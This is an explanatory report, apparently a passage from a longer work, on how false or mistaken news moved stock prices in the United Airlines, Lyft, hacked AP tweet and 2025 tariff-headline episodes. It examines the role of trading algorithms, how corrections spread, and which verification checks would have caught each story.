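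*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs what followed. The summary went to Bloomberg at about 10:53, when United was trading at $11.85. The price began falling sharply at about 10:57 and was down 75%, at $3.00, by 11:00. It had recovered to around $8 when Nasdaq halted trading at about 11:07. Bloomberg carried United's denial at 11:16, and trading resumed at 12:30 near $11.25. United closed at $10.92, 11.2% below Friday's close.

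Carvalho and colleagues put the Bloomberg headline at about 11:03, three minutes after the price reached its lowest point. The first sellers may have seen the summary, which was already on Bloomberg's service, or heard about it from someone who had seen it. Press accounts give slightly different times, so the exact order is uncertain. The rebound from $3 to $8 came before Bloomberg published any denial, which suggests that some buyers had already worked out the story was wrong or thought $3 was cheap.

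Richard Lehmann, who ran the newsletter, blamed computerised trading for the speed of the fall: "when a price moves, a lot of sell orders get triggered automatically." He was describing programs that react to prices rather than to news. His guess is plausible, but he had no order records, and he had some interest in an explanation that went beyond his reporter's mistake. Lei and Li (2012), in *Short‐lived information and order strategies*, provide better evidence. They found that traders in the episode used intermarket sweep orders, which take the quotes on an exchange at once without waiting for better prices elsewhere. Trades became more frequent and spread over more exchanges, but did not become larger. Automated selling would produce this pattern, but so would people selling in a hurry through brokers whose software split up their orders.

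The Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* reports that Nasdaq refused to cancel the trades, so they stood in this case too. Shares in American, Continental, Delta and US Airways also fell, although the article wasn't about them. They lost between 26% and 32% at their lowest points, and the four airlines and United were together briefly worth about $3.5 billion less.

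### Who was to blame for the old date

Tribune argued that it had published nothing new. A link to an old story had appeared on a list, and the story's web address had not changed. Google's crawler had visited that address on 2 and 3 September and had apparently treated the article as old news. Tribune also said it had asked Google months earlier to stop crawling its newspapers' sites for Google News. Google said the Sun-Sentinel had caused the confusion by listing the article as popular and putting a current date above it.

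The two companies hardly disagree about the facts. Their logs record the crawler's visit to the article at the same second and the first reader's arrival from Google News two seconds apart. They dispute whether a publisher should mark old articles clearly or an aggregator should recognise them without help. Both programs worked as their designers intended, with the popularity list counting visits and the crawler taking the only date it could find.

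A person could have caught the mistake by reading the article. It gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the shares were trading at around $12, and the readers' comments below it dated from 2002. In a statement quoted by Out-Law News, Tribune complained that apparently nobody who passed the story along had read it. Lehmann replied that his reporter had relied on the date and the rest of the page, which included an item about Hurricane Ike, then in the news.

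Bloomberg's share of the blame is harder to judge. Ryan Chittum of the Columbia Journalism Review thought it "a bit silly" to fault Bloomberg for an error by a third party whose items it merely carried, according to Talking Biz News' *Examining Bloomberg's role in the United Airlines bankruptcy snafu* (2008). That seems fair as a matter of journalism, but a trader or program that relies on whatever comes through Bloomberg will also rely on the newsletter's items.

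### Why United took a week to recover

Economists can rarely observe how a price responds to entirely false news. Carvalho and colleagues treated the United episode as a natural experiment because a false report arrived by accident and a full correction followed within about half an hour. If the correction cancels the effect of the report, the price should return to where it would have been without either.

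To estimate where that was, they modelled United's return from three other returns:

*r*(United) = *c* + *a* × *r*(market) + *b* × *r*(airlines) + *d* × *r*(oil) + error

Each return is measured over 15 minutes and, except for the error, in excess of a risk-free interest rate. The market is the S&P 500, and "airlines" is a worldwide index in which United's weight was only about 2%. They fitted the model to 3,394 intervals from March 2008 to the Friday before the episode. Other things equal, a 1% rise in the market went with a rise of about 1.9% in United, and a rise in oil went with a fall in United. To estimate the path of United's price without the false story, they then fed in the actual market, airline and oil returns after 8 September and added up the predictions.

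The model explained 40% of the variation in United's returns, so the path is only approximate. Its typical error was 1.3% per interval, and the accumulated error grows with the square root of the number of intervals. After three trading days of 26 intervals each, the accumulated error is about 1.3% × √78, or 11.5%, and a gap has to be about twice that to stand out clearly.

United's price stayed more than two standard errors below the predicted path until the end of the third trading day. It fell further, to $9.12, on 11 September, three days after everybody could have known the story was false. Over the rest of that week the gap averaged 19% and reached 25%. The gap closed on 16 September, the seventh trading day, and over the following week United traded within 0.3% of the prediction on average.

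Carvalho and colleagues tested three explanations and found little support for any of them:

- **Liquidity.** The shock might have driven traders away and left the stock harder to sell, which would lower its price. But the gap between the best buying and selling prices at the close was six cents on the day itself and never more than three cents on the days after, close to normal. Trading volume was, if anything, above what a similar model predicted.
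- **Distrust of news about United.** Investors who doubt the quality of information may assume the worst, and so respond more strongly to bad news than to good. The theory predicts unusually large price swings and more extreme falls than rises. Neither appeared after the first day.
- **The banking crisis.** United had a large financing deal with JPMorgan Chase, which was demanding more collateral from the investment bank Lehman Brothers that same week. Investors might have feared that United would be next. Adding bank shares to the model changed almost nothing.

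Two of the researchers, Carvalho and Klagge (2011), later wrote that they had to leave the question unanswered.

The other four US airlines recovered about as slowly, which Carvalho and colleagues interpret as contagion from the false story. But something else may have held down US airline shares that week without affecting oil, the wider market or the worldwide index, and the model would have attributed its effect to the false report. The report clearly caused the sudden falls on the Monday morning, but its effect on prices in the days after is less certain.

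Two earlier hoaxes give the finding some support, because in both cases the price had not fully reversed by the close. Emulex ended the day down 6.5%, and Pairgain Technologies closed up 10.3% after a fake takeover story in 1999. Carvalho and colleagues would have expected hoaxes to reverse more completely, since the forger trades to profit from the reversal. But Jakob bought only 6,500 Emulex shares, too few to make a visible difference when 2.3 million changed hands during the plunge.

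### Lyft, February 2024

Lyft published its results after the market closed on 13 February 2024. It stated in the release that one of its profit margins would grow by 500 basis points (five percentage points) during the year. The correct figure was 50 basis points (half a percentage point).

Shares rose by as much as 67% in after-hours trading, according to *Lyft's monumental 'clerical error' in a press release sent its shares soaring* (Mufarech, 2024). Less than an hour after the release, the finance chief, Erin Brewer, held a call with analysts and gave the figure as 50. When an analyst asked about it, Brewer confirmed that the release was wrong (Fortune, 2024). The price began to fall almost immediately. Mufarech reports that it had largely returned to its starting level by 8 p.m., while Quartz reports a price of $14.05 that evening, down from a high of $19.70.

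The typing error accounted for only part of the 67% jump. Lyft had also beaten forecasts for bookings and profit, and its shares rose 35% the next day, when the correct figure was known (CFO Dive). If the true results justified a 35% rise, the peak price was about 24% too high (1.67 / 1.35 ≈ 1.24). In *Lyft Corrects Earnings Margin Gain to 50 Basis Points From 500* (2024), Bloomberg wrote only that the forecast "may have contributed" to the jump.

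Simple arithmetic would have exposed the error. In the last quarter of 2023, Lyft had adjusted earnings of $66.6 million on bookings of $3.72 billion, a margin of 1.8%. Adding five percentage points would have raised earnings on the same bookings to about $250 million a quarter, yet Lyft was forecasting at most $55 million for the first quarter of 2024.

Who bought during that hour is unknown. None of these accounts identifies a trading algorithm or gives second-by-second prices, which could have provided weak evidence of automated trading. A program like the one in the Chevron example, with a stored margin forecast, would have read 500 as far above the forecast and bought, but people also had most of an hour to make the same mistake. The correction would have been harder for software to use because it came first in speech. A program that read only company releases would have kept the wrong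 figure until Lyft updated the text.

The reports mention no trading halt or cancelled trades. Brad Foster, a securities lawyer, told Mufarech that Lyft had corrected itself quickly and that mistakes are not securities fraud.

### What a check would have caught

All three stories arrived through channels that traders had reason to trust. Internet Wire issued the Emulex release, Bloomberg carried the item about United, and Lyft wrote its own release. A program that checked only whether the source was genuine would have accepted all three. Internet Wire could have stopped the forged release by asking Emulex whether it had sent it, but traders who saw the release could judge it only by Internet Wire's name.

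| Check | Emulex | United | Lyft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the item come from a recognised source? | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Is the date on it current? | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| When did the text first appear? | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Does the claim fit other known figures? | Doubtful | Headline passes, article fails | Fails |
| Do other outlets report it? | Passes | Fails | Passes, if they copy the release |

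A date check would catch only the United story, and only if it found the original date. Google's software checked the date, but the page gave the wrong one. A program that compared the text with an archive would have found the 2002 version.

Plausibility checks work best on numbers, as with Lyft. For United, they depend on how much of the article is available to check. The full article contained the 97-cent share price, but the headline on Bloomberg's terminals was only "United Airlines files for Ch. 11 to cut costs", and a second bankruptcy was believable for an airline that had just lost $2.7 billion in a quarter. With Emulex, the head of the rival service Business Wire told Sutel that the sudden reversal in earnings, the garbled wording and a mismatch between headline and text should have raised suspicion. However, bad wording is a weak test now that an LLM can fix it, and a sudden reversal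 doesn't show that a story is false, because real accounting scandals also start with one.

Checking for a second outlet would have exposed the false story about United. When Lehmann's phone started ringing, he searched Bloomberg for other reports of the bankruptcy, found none and asked for the item to be removed. The same check would have failed for Emulex. CNBC, Dow Jones and CBS MarketWatch followed Bloomberg, according to CBS News, and all of them were repeating one forged document. For Lyft, the best second source was the script for Brewer's call, which had the right number, but investors didn't hear it until after the shares had soared.

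## The hacked Associated Press tweet of April 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The tweet moved the whole US stock market, whereas the false stories about Emulex, United and Lyft each moved one company's shares, or at most one industry's. Share prices fell for about two minutes and recovered within about three more.

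The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, claimed responsibility. The New York Times' *Twitter Speaks, Markets Listen and Fears Rise* (2013) reports that the group had also attacked CBS, NPR and the BBC, in retaliation for what it considered one-sided coverage of the Syrian civil war. The group's motive therefore seems to have been political, not financial.

The account had nearly two million followers. Earlier that month, Bloomberg had begun showing selected tweets on its terminals, which had more than 310,000 subscribers, and the false report appeared there too. Twitter users reposted it 4,000 times in less than five minutes, according to Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading*.

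### Five minutes of trading

The exact tweet times below come from a study of the episode, *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016). The index levels come from Bloomberg's report that afternoon, *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* (Wang, Kisling and Lam, 2013).

| New York time | Event | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 13:07 | Last prices before the tweet | about 1,578 |
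| 13:07:50 | The false tweet appears | |
| By 13:10 | Prices reach their lowest point | 1,563.03 |
| 13:10:02 | An AP reporter tweets that hackers have taken the account | |
| 13:10:06 | A White House correspondent tweets that the account seems hacked | |
| About 13:13 | The index has recovered | |
| 16:00 | Market closes | 1,578.78 |

News reports put the loss at $136 billion. Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013) explains that the figure comes from a 0.93% fall in the index, whose companies were worth about $14.6 trillion. It therefore values every share at the latest price, including the great majority that nobody sold. Other estimates run from $121 billion, in WatersTechnology's *Post ‘Hash Crash,’ Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues*, to $140 billion, in The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013). The estimates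 probably differ because they measure the fall between slightly different moments.

The amount that sellers actually lost was far smaller. The E-mini, the most heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500, fell from 1,573 to 1,557 and was back at 1,573 within five minutes. The Fiscal Times reports that more than 620,000 of these contracts changed hands between 1:09 and 1:12 p.m. Each contract gains or loses $50 per index point, so a person who sold one at the very bottom received $800 less than before the tweet. Even if all 620,000 had traded at the bottom, the sellers would have given up about $500 million, and the buyers would have gained it. Most must have traded at better prices. (Sales of shares and of other contracts would come on top.)

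Some of the people who lost money had probably placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level but do not buy back when it recovers.

### Bonds, currencies and commodities

The tweet moved other markets in the directions expected after an attack. Forno (2013), in *False Rumor of Explosion at White House Causes Stocks to Briefly Plunge*, circulated a news report from that afternoon in which floor traders in Chicago sold S&P futures and bought futures on 10-year US government bonds. More than 180,000 of the bond futures traded in the same three minutes. Bond prices jumped and oil fell. The VIX, an index of how much movement options traders expect in share prices, rose from 13.6 to 14.87. The Fiscal Times lists currencies among the markets that moved but gives no figures for them.

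Canada's main share index fell by 0.3% and Brazil's by 0.5%. On the Toronto exchange, Baldauf and Mollner counted 489 securities that fell, 219 that rose and 1,405 that did not move. Mining shares tended to rise, while bank shares tended to fall. This pattern looks like a response to bad news rather than indiscriminate selling caused by a malfunction. It doesn't show whether people or programs did the selling, since programs that trade only on prices can also spread a price move.

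### How much liquidity disappeared

Accounts differ on what happened to the order book. Businessweek's *How many HFT firms actually use Twitter* (2013) reported that liquidity dried up as high-frequency trading firms, which use very fast programs, backed out of the market. Its evidence was a chart from Nanex, a company that sells trading software and tracks market data. Nanex's founder, Eric Hunsader, told Fortune that "20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds", a faster retreat than in the Flash Crash of May 2010. By volume he presumably meant orders waiting in the book, since the number of trades soared.

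Bryan Durkin of CME, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, described the same minutes very differently. He told the CFTC, the US futures regulator, that there was "a great deal of liquidity" and that the price had moved step by step without a gap, according to the transcript of its *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2013). CME has an interest in its market looking orderly, but Durkin and Hunsader could both be right, because an order book can lose a fifth of its orders and still have some at every price.

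Hunsader's 20% is also too small to explain most of the fall. If an order book loses a fifth of its orders evenly, the same amount of selling moves the price 25% further, which would turn a 0.8% fall into a 1% fall. The effect would be larger if the missing orders were mostly the ones closest to the current price, or if more orders disappeared later.

Baldauf and Mollner provide firmer evidence, though from a Toronto fund that tracks the S&P 500. Before the tweet, the gap between the fund's best buying and selling prices was nearly always one cent, and afterwards it was occasionally wider. But one cent was the minimum, so the gap could have stayed the same even as orders became scarcer. Traders told Reuters that the gap in US bond futures had widened sharply.

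Baldauf and Mollner also compared faster and slower brokerages. They ranked each by how often it had traded at newly set prices that morning, which a firm can do only if it gets its quotes in early. They then counted the trades that each one made through quotes it had already posted. Compared with the morning, and relative to slower brokerages, the faster ones made these changes:

| Period | Change in trades through posted quotes |
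|---|---|
| 13:07:40 to 13:08:10 | 11.55 fewer lots per second |
| 13:08:10 to 13:10:00 | 46.29 more lots per second |

The faster brokerages seem to have withdrawn their quotes at first, then returned with new ones about 20 seconds after the tweet, while the market was still falling. This is evidence against the idea that fast firms left and stayed away, at least in Toronto. The initial withdrawal also occurred in shares whose prices never moved. Baldauf and Mollner suggest that fast firms cancelled quotes as a precaution, before they knew which shares the news would affect.

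The study has two important limits here. Its data show trades but not cancellations, so the withdrawal is an inference. Each brokerage may also trade for many clients, some fast and some slow.

Human traders also withdrew from the market. Paul Sacks, a gold trader in New York, told Reuters that he pulled all his bids and offers as soon as gold started "acting a little weird", because he wanted to know why.

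In *Meltdown Moments*, Chilton (2013), a commissioner at the futures regulator, thought high-frequency traders had probably made money both as prices fell and as they recovered. In Toronto, a faster brokerage's advantage over a slower one was 0.79 Canadian dollars per second, or about $110 over the 140 seconds that Baldauf and Mollner studied. This estimate covers only trades through posted quotes on one exchange and values them before the recovery. Firms that sold actively in the much larger US market could have made far more.

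### Who sold first

Traders soon blamed programs that read headlines. "No human believed the story," Rick Fier of Conifer Securities told Wang and colleagues. Jonathan Corpina, who worked on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, suggested that these programs may have started selling, that others then joined in, and that programs on the buying side cancelled their orders. The next day Businessweek called a similar account "the consensus", but added that nobody would know for months what had happened.

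None of them identified a program or an order. They argue mostly from the speed of the fall, and Fier's version is too strong, since human floor traders in Chicago sold in response to the tweet.

Hunsader thought that people made the first trades because, by his estimate, high-frequency firms did not react until 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most algorithms respond to data within milliseconds. Most also respond only to specific kinds of news, such as the monthly jobs figures. He believed that programs following the market then joined the selling. He did not defend these firms, and compared their machines to lemmings.

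At the futures regulator's meeting a week later, two industry figures took a similar view of the first trades. Keith Fishe, a member of the regulator's subcommittee on high-frequency trading, found it hard to believe that a program had read the tweet and sold, because there had been "a pretty good lag" between the tweet and the trade that moved the market. Larry Tabb, founder of the research firm TABB Group, said few firms traded on tweets yet because software had trouble interpreting them. He expected that the same report on a paid Dow Jones news feed would have caused a much more severe reaction.

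The 15-second delay is good evidence against a simple program that sells on the word "explosions", but weaker evidence against machine reading in general. Baldauf and Mollner were unsure how well the clocks of Twitter and the Toronto exchange matched, so they started their first period ten seconds before the tweet. If Hunsader had the same problem with US data, the true delay could have been several seconds shorter or longer. A cautious program might also wait to see whether a story spreads. This one got 4,000 reposts in under five minutes, an average of more than 13 a second, so such a program could have needed several seconds to notice that it was spreading.

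The technology for machine reading already existed. StreamBase, a supplier to high-speed trading firms, had let clients feed tweets into their programs since 2009, according to Fortune. DataSift, which had more than 20 clients in finance, filtered posts and delivered the relevant ones in two to three milliseconds. A program could therefore have read the tweet and sold within 15 seconds, but this does not establish that one did.

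Based on the public evidence, Hunsader's account is more likely. The accounts differ mainly on the first few seconds. Both include a feedback loop in which some programs sold because prices were falling and others cancelled their orders.

### The records that could settle it

To find out who sold first, an investigator would need the first large sell orders after 13:07:50, the accounts that sent them and logs of what each program had just received. If a program received the tweet and sent a sell order before prices moved, that would support the explanation that programs sold in response to the tweet. Hunsader would be right if people entered the first orders and programs sold only after the price had dropped. The Toronto data can't distinguish between these explanations, because a fast firm would have withdrawn its quotes whether it had read the tweet or seen US futures fall.

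Exchanges keep records of orders, and the firms may have kept logs. The New York Times reported that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated 28 futures contracts over the five minutes before and after the hack, looking for unusual trades and investors who had profited from them. That is a sensible way to catch someone who knew about the hoax in advance, but it would not necessarily show what prompted the first sale. The SEC said it was also looking into the episode. Neither agency appears to have published an answer.

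The CFTC and the SEC both had gaps in their data. Gensler (2013) said in *Statement of Chairman Gary Gensler before the Technology Advisory Committee* that the CFTC still had to finish a rule that would let it identify who owned and controlled futures accounts. The SEC's new MIDAS system could reconstruct the order books of US shares to the microsecond. The SEC could have used it to test Hunsader's claim about disappearing orders, but MIDAS drew on the exchanges' data feeds, which do not name the traders.

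Gensler also said the episode had reminded him to finish a paper on safeguards for automated trading. The CFTC (2013) published it that September as a request for comment, not a set of rules.

### The "hack crash" study

Media scholars Tero Karppi and Kate Crawford wrote the best-known academic interpretation of the episode, *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*. They describe one set of programs that mines Twitter for information and another that makes automated trades and steers the stock market. They argue that social media are becoming more powerful because they connect human conversation to automated systems in contagious and highly volatile ways.

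Karppi and Crawford acknowledge that it is difficult to establish what caused the crash because it happened so fast and the algorithms are secret. They therefore analysed what commentators had said about it. This is a reasonable way to study how people understood the crash, but it can't show what the algorithms did, because the commentators were mostly guessing. If many commentators blamed programs that read headlines, those programs will be prominent in a study of their comments, whether or not any such program traded that day.

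The trading data support parts of the argument, since tweets reached trading firms through automated channels and the fall spread quickly from one market to another. Karppi (2015) wrote in *Humans are losing the battle against social media algorithms* that computer systems make decisions "quicker than we can comprehend", which fits the data less well. It is true of a single cancelled quote, but the whole fall lasted more than two minutes, which gave people time to read the tweet, sell, and phone someone to ask whether it was true.

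Privacy International adds, in its summary of the crash, that the trading algorithms worked as their designers intended. For firms that post quotes, the Toronto results are consistent with this. For the programs that supposedly read the tweet, nobody can check the claim until somebody identifies one. (Researchers have since replayed the tweet to AI trading agents in a simulated market, where they can record every decision.)

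### How the correction spread

Hackers controlled the AP's main account, so the AP could not use it to correct the false report. One of its reporters, Sam Hananel, posted the first clear correction from his own account 2 minutes and 12 seconds after the false tweet. Four seconds later Evan McMorris-Santoro, a correspondent in the White House basement, reposted the false report with a note that the account seemed hacked. The AP's communications team also tweeted a correction from a separate account, according to Pepitone (2013). The main account was soon suspended, according to Alexander Tabb's *Manipulation, Terrorism or Blowback*. The AP told other news organisations that the report was "bogus", and the White House confirmed that the president was fine.

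The Toronto fund reached its lowest price just over two minutes after the false tweet, at about the time of the first corrections, so the corrections probably caused most of the recovery. United's shares, by contrast, had begun to rebound before Bloomberg carried any denial. Some traders had doubts before the corrections. Corpina phoned a client who worked two blocks from the White House and who was looking at the building and could see nothing wrong. Other traders on the floor noticed that Bloomberg and CNBC television had nothing about an explosion.

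No trading halt interrupted the fall. A drop of about 1% was far too small to stop the whole market. Shares in most companies would pause only after losing 10% in five minutes, and large ones such as Apple and Exxon Mobil had lost about 1%. The automatic stops at CME and at ICE, another futures exchange, did not trigger either, because they were designed for sudden gaps in price, not a steady slide over two minutes. A rule strict enough to stop a 1% fall would also have stopped the market from responding to a real attack. At the CFTC's meeting, committee member Cliff Lewis asked how far prices should reasonably have moved if the report had been true.

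Checking the source would not have helped, since the tweet came from the AP's real, verified account. A program that followed only that account would have received the false report but no correction. Looking for a second source would have worked, as it did for the traders who glanced at the television. But Evelyn Fuhrer, another member of the committee, thought the market had been lucky that the hackers took over only one news feed. If they had posted the same story from several feeds at once, anybody looking for confirmation would have found the false story repeated elsewhere.

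## The false tariff headline of April 2025

On the morning of 7 April 2025, a false headline about US tariffs spread from social media to CNBC and Reuters, and the S&P 500 rose by nearly 6% in ten minutes. Traders who looked for confirmation could find several sources carrying the false headline, whereas in 2013 they had found no second source for the AP's tweet.

President Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world on 2 April. Over the next two days the S&P 500 fell 10.5% and lost about $5 trillion in value, according to Carew and Kashyap's *US STOCKS-Dow, S&P 500 end wild session lower*. Bill Ackman, a hedge fund manager who had supported Trump, publicly proposed a 90-day "time out" that Sunday.

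### From an interview to a wire story

On Monday morning a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, whether the president would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett began his answer with "Yeah" but committed to nothing, saying that the decision was up to the president and that more than 50 countries were negotiating. From 10:11, users on X posted that he had said Trump was considering such a pause for every country except China.

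The times below come mainly from CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025), Czopek, and The Insider's *U.S. stock market soars, then crashes within 30 minutes*. The dollar figures are from Dow Jones Market Data, cited in Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

| New York time | Text | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
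| About 8:30 | Hassett's interview | |
| 9:30 | | Opens lower, then falls to 4.7% below Friday's close |
| About 9:45 | | A small rally begins |
| 10:01 | The European Commission publishes an offer to drop duties on US industrial goods | |
| 10:08 | | Start of the ten minutes in which the index gains $2.4 trillion |
| 10:09 | Two X account holders later say the headline was already circulating | The rally speeds up |
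| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with about 700 followers, posts it | |
| 10:12 | | Cheers on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an X account with about 850,000 followers, posts it | |
| 10:15 | CNBC's anchors read it out | |
| By 10:18 | CNBC shows it in a banner | Peaks at about 3.4% above Friday's close |
| 10:19 to 10:20 | Reuters publishes it, citing CNBC | Already falling |
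| 10:33 | CNBC reports a White House denial | |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X denies it | |
| 10:41 | | Has lost $2.5 trillion since the peak |
| 12:28 | Reuters withdraws its story | |
| 16:00 | | Closes down 0.2% |

Walter Bloomberg is an anonymous account that reposts financial headlines and has no connection with Bloomberg News. Some outlets reported that the denial came about an hour after the rumour, but the two precise times in the table fit the price record better.

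### Why outlets reported anything from 3% to 10%

Carew and Kashyap reported that the S&P 500 had briefly risen more than 3%. The Financial Times put the rise at nearly 6%, as Opanasenko reports in *FT*. ThinkAdvisor's *Stocks swing wildly with tariff headlines sparking volatility* (2025) gave more than 7%, ABC News' *Dow closes 349 points lower after roller coaster trading amid tariff fallout* (2025) gave 8.5%, and RTÉ's *False X post blamed for US markets' rollercoaster day* gave almost 10%. These figures mostly agree once the index and starting point behind each are taken into account.

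| Figure | Index | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3% | S&P 500 | Friday's close to Monday's high | Carew and Kashyap |
| Nearly 6% | S&P 500 | From the headline to the high, about ten minutes | Opanasenko |
| More than 7% | S&P 500 | A fall of 4% plus a rise of more than 3%, both rounded | ThinkAdvisor |
| 8.5% | S&P 500 | Monday's low to Monday's high | ABC News |
| Almost 10% | Probably the Nasdaq Composite | Monday's low to about its high | RTÉ |

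RTÉ did not name an index and put the whole rise between 10:05 and 10:15. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite best matches its report. MT Newswires' *US Equity Indexes Swing Wildly After Touching 52-Week Lows* (2025) gives the index's low that morning as 14,784. A 10:25 *Stock Market Update* (2025) from the market commentary service Briefing.com showed it at 16,255, just under 10% higher. The S&P 500 was already back near Friday's close in that update, so the Nasdaq figure was probably a few minutes old. The Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 2,595 points from its low, or 7.1%.

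Axios' *Two days of historic volatility roil the markets* (2025) reports that the S&P 500 rose 8.3% from low to high in 34 minutes. Since the peak came at 10:18, the climb would have started at 9:44, long before any known version of the headline.

The dollar figures give a rough idea of how much of the rise came before the headline. If a 10.5% fall was a loss of $5 trillion, the companies in the index were worth about $42.6 trillion on Friday evening and $44 trillion at Monday's peak. A gain of $2.4 trillion in ten minutes is therefore 5.8%, which matches the Financial Times figure. On these figures, the index was only about 2% below Friday's close at 10:08, so it had already made about 30% of its climb. Some reports overstated the headline's effect by attributing the full 8.5% rise to it.

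### What moved prices before the first post

The early part of the rally has several possible causes. The European offer came out at 10:01. ABC News credited a post in which Trump wrote that countries "from all over the World are talking to us". Briefing.com suggested in its 10:25 *Stock Market Update* that some buying was technical, because the S&P 500 had just fallen to 20% below its recent peak, the usual definition of a bear market.

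The two minutes from 10:09 to 10:11 are harder to explain. The New World's *Was Trump’s market carnage the plan all along?* notes that the rally sped up before either of the best-known X posts. Hammer Capital's owner later wrote that "trading desks started sending out this headline at 10:09". If so, the headline began in private messages, and programs that read X got it late. But the owner had first told NBC News that the headline came from CNBC and Reuters, citing a Reuters headline published nine minutes after the Hammer Capital post. A supposed Goldman Sachs note containing the headline also circulated afterwards, but the bank searched its emails and found no evidence that the note was authentic.

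Alternatively, prices may have been rising for other reasons, and somebody supplied an explanation. Most of that explanation could have come from the interview. Daily Dot suggests people mistook a stray "yep" from Hassett for his answer. That would explain the 90 days but not the exception for China, which Hassett never mentioned, so somebody must have added it, by mistake or on purpose.

### How the price rise became evidence

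The person behind Walter Bloomberg told The Wall Street Journal that they had searched the main newswires for the headline and found nothing. They traced it to a post by a trading firm. "Given the market movement (+4.5%), I deemed the headline reliable," they wrote in a message reproduced by Wealth Professional.

A price rise is weak evidence for a headline that may have caused the rise. Traders who can't tell a false headline from a true one will buy on the false one almost as often. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks a headline has a 50% chance of being true, and that a true headline would set off a rally like this 90% of the time and a false one 80% of the time. Seeing the rally should raise the reader's estimate from 50% to only 53%. The rise would be stronger evidence if some buyers had information of their own, such as a call from the White House, but a price chart does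 not show what buyers know.

CNBC's anchors also saw the market turn first, then searched their screens for a wire alert that would explain it. "I think we can go with this headline," said Carl Quintanilla. His colleague David Faber added that they were still trying to find out where it came from. Their guest, the finance professor Jeremy Siegel, called it "huge". Meanwhile a CNBC employee, wrongly believing that somebody had confirmed the report, put it in the on-screen banner without Faber's caveat.

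CNBC later said it had "aired unconfirmed information in a banner". Reuters said it had published its story "drawing from a headline on CNBC".

The posts and the CNBC broadcast came out while prices were still rising, so they could have brought in more buyers and completed the feedback loop. The public record doesn't show whether buyers were responding to them or had seen the headline earlier. Reuters can't have added to the rise, because its story appeared a minute or two after the index peaked.

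Prices also started falling before the denial. At 10:25, *Stock Market Update* reported that the S&P 500 was roughly level with Friday's close and called the reports unconfirmed. So by 10:25, eight minutes before CNBC reported that the White House had called the story "fake news", the index had already given up more than half of what it would lose by 10:41. Presumably some sellers had noticed that nobody could find a source.

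### Several outlets, one claim

By 10:20, a trader looking for a second source could find the headline on several X accounts, CNBC and Reuters. Benzinga, a small newswire, also carried it, and The New World reports that Benzinga's item then appeared on Bloomberg's platform. Bloomberg News itself did not publish the headline, according to NDTV's *This Is Madness*.

*Corroboration* is confirmation by a second source that did not copy the first. None of these outlets is known to have gotten the claim from Hassett or the White House. Reuters relied on CNBC, CNBC relied on a headline it could not trace, and Walter Bloomberg relied partly on the price. If the first version was wrong, every later one was wrong too. A program that scored the claim by counting outlets would have raised its score every few minutes.

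A spelling mistake suggests how closely the outlets copied one another. CNN transcribed CNBC's banner as "all countries expect China", with "expect" instead of "except", and Gizmodo's *Stocks Plunge After Trump Declares Web Rumor on Tariffs ‘Fake News’* reports the same mistake in an archived copy of the Reuters story. Wealth Professional gives the banner with the correct spelling, so CNN may have transcribed it wrongly. Text-comparison software could use a shared error like this to treat two reports as one.

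The attribution changed as the story spread. The archived Reuters story said Hassett had spoken "in an interview", without saying which. FXStreet's *White House* then wrote that several outlets, including Reuters, had reported that Hassett *told CNBC* about the pause. CNBC, which had repeated the rumour, was now the place where Hassett had supposedly said it. A reader would reasonably take an interview with CNBC as strong confirmation.

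At least one journalist noticed this as it happened. At 10:14, investingLive's *A report says Hassett says Trump mulling 90-day pause on tariffs* (2025) warned readers to be careful because people were citing CNBC, but "CNBC didn't report it, they reported that other people were reporting it".

Two independent checks were available. A journalist had posted a clip of the Fox interview on X at 8:33, and anyone who found it could hear that Hassett had not said what the headline attributed to him. A newsroom could also have called the White House, a step that Jane Kirtley, a professor of media ethics, described to Czopek as the "missing piece". But getting an answer could take longer than the whole rally. According to AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025), the White House at first seemed as confused as everyone else and took 20 minutes to reject the report.

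### What algorithms did that morning

Many accounts attributed much of the market's reaction to algorithms. NBC News wrote that investors had "instantly digested" the headline, many of them through software that parses information for signals to buy or sell. Wealth Professional, summarising The Wall Street Journal, mentioned high-frequency trading reactions. Market Index's *How a false X post triggered a brief trillion dollar rally* suggested that funds using such software had probably fuelled the rise. None of them identified a specific program, firm or order.

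Software that trades on news certainly exists, and some of it probably bought, but people bought too. At the brokerage Siebert in Manhattan, the head trader was screaming the news across the room. Mark Malek, the firm's chief investment officer, told Bloomberg that he had not believed it and had then seen prices soar seconds later. The owner of Hammer Capital said publicly that they had traded on the swing. The rise took ten minutes, which gave people plenty of time to buy, and it is impossible to tell from minute-by-minute prices whether machines bought in a burst in the first second after a post.

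Axios argued instead that long-term investors could not tell what the tariffs would do to company profits, so they held back and left price-setting to algorithms that trade on prices. This is plausible for the week as a whole, but Axios gave no data on who was trading.

### Thin order books and hope for good news

Two other conditions help explain why one headline moved prices so far, whoever was buying.

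CME Group's *Reassessing liquidity beyond order book depth* measured liquidity in E-mini futures by counting the orders waiting near the best price between 10:00 and 10:15 each morning. The number fell by 27% in the week of 31 March and by a further 68% in the week of 7 April, which left about 23% of the earlier depth (0.73 × 0.32). If the order book thinned evenly, the same purchase would move the price about four times as far.

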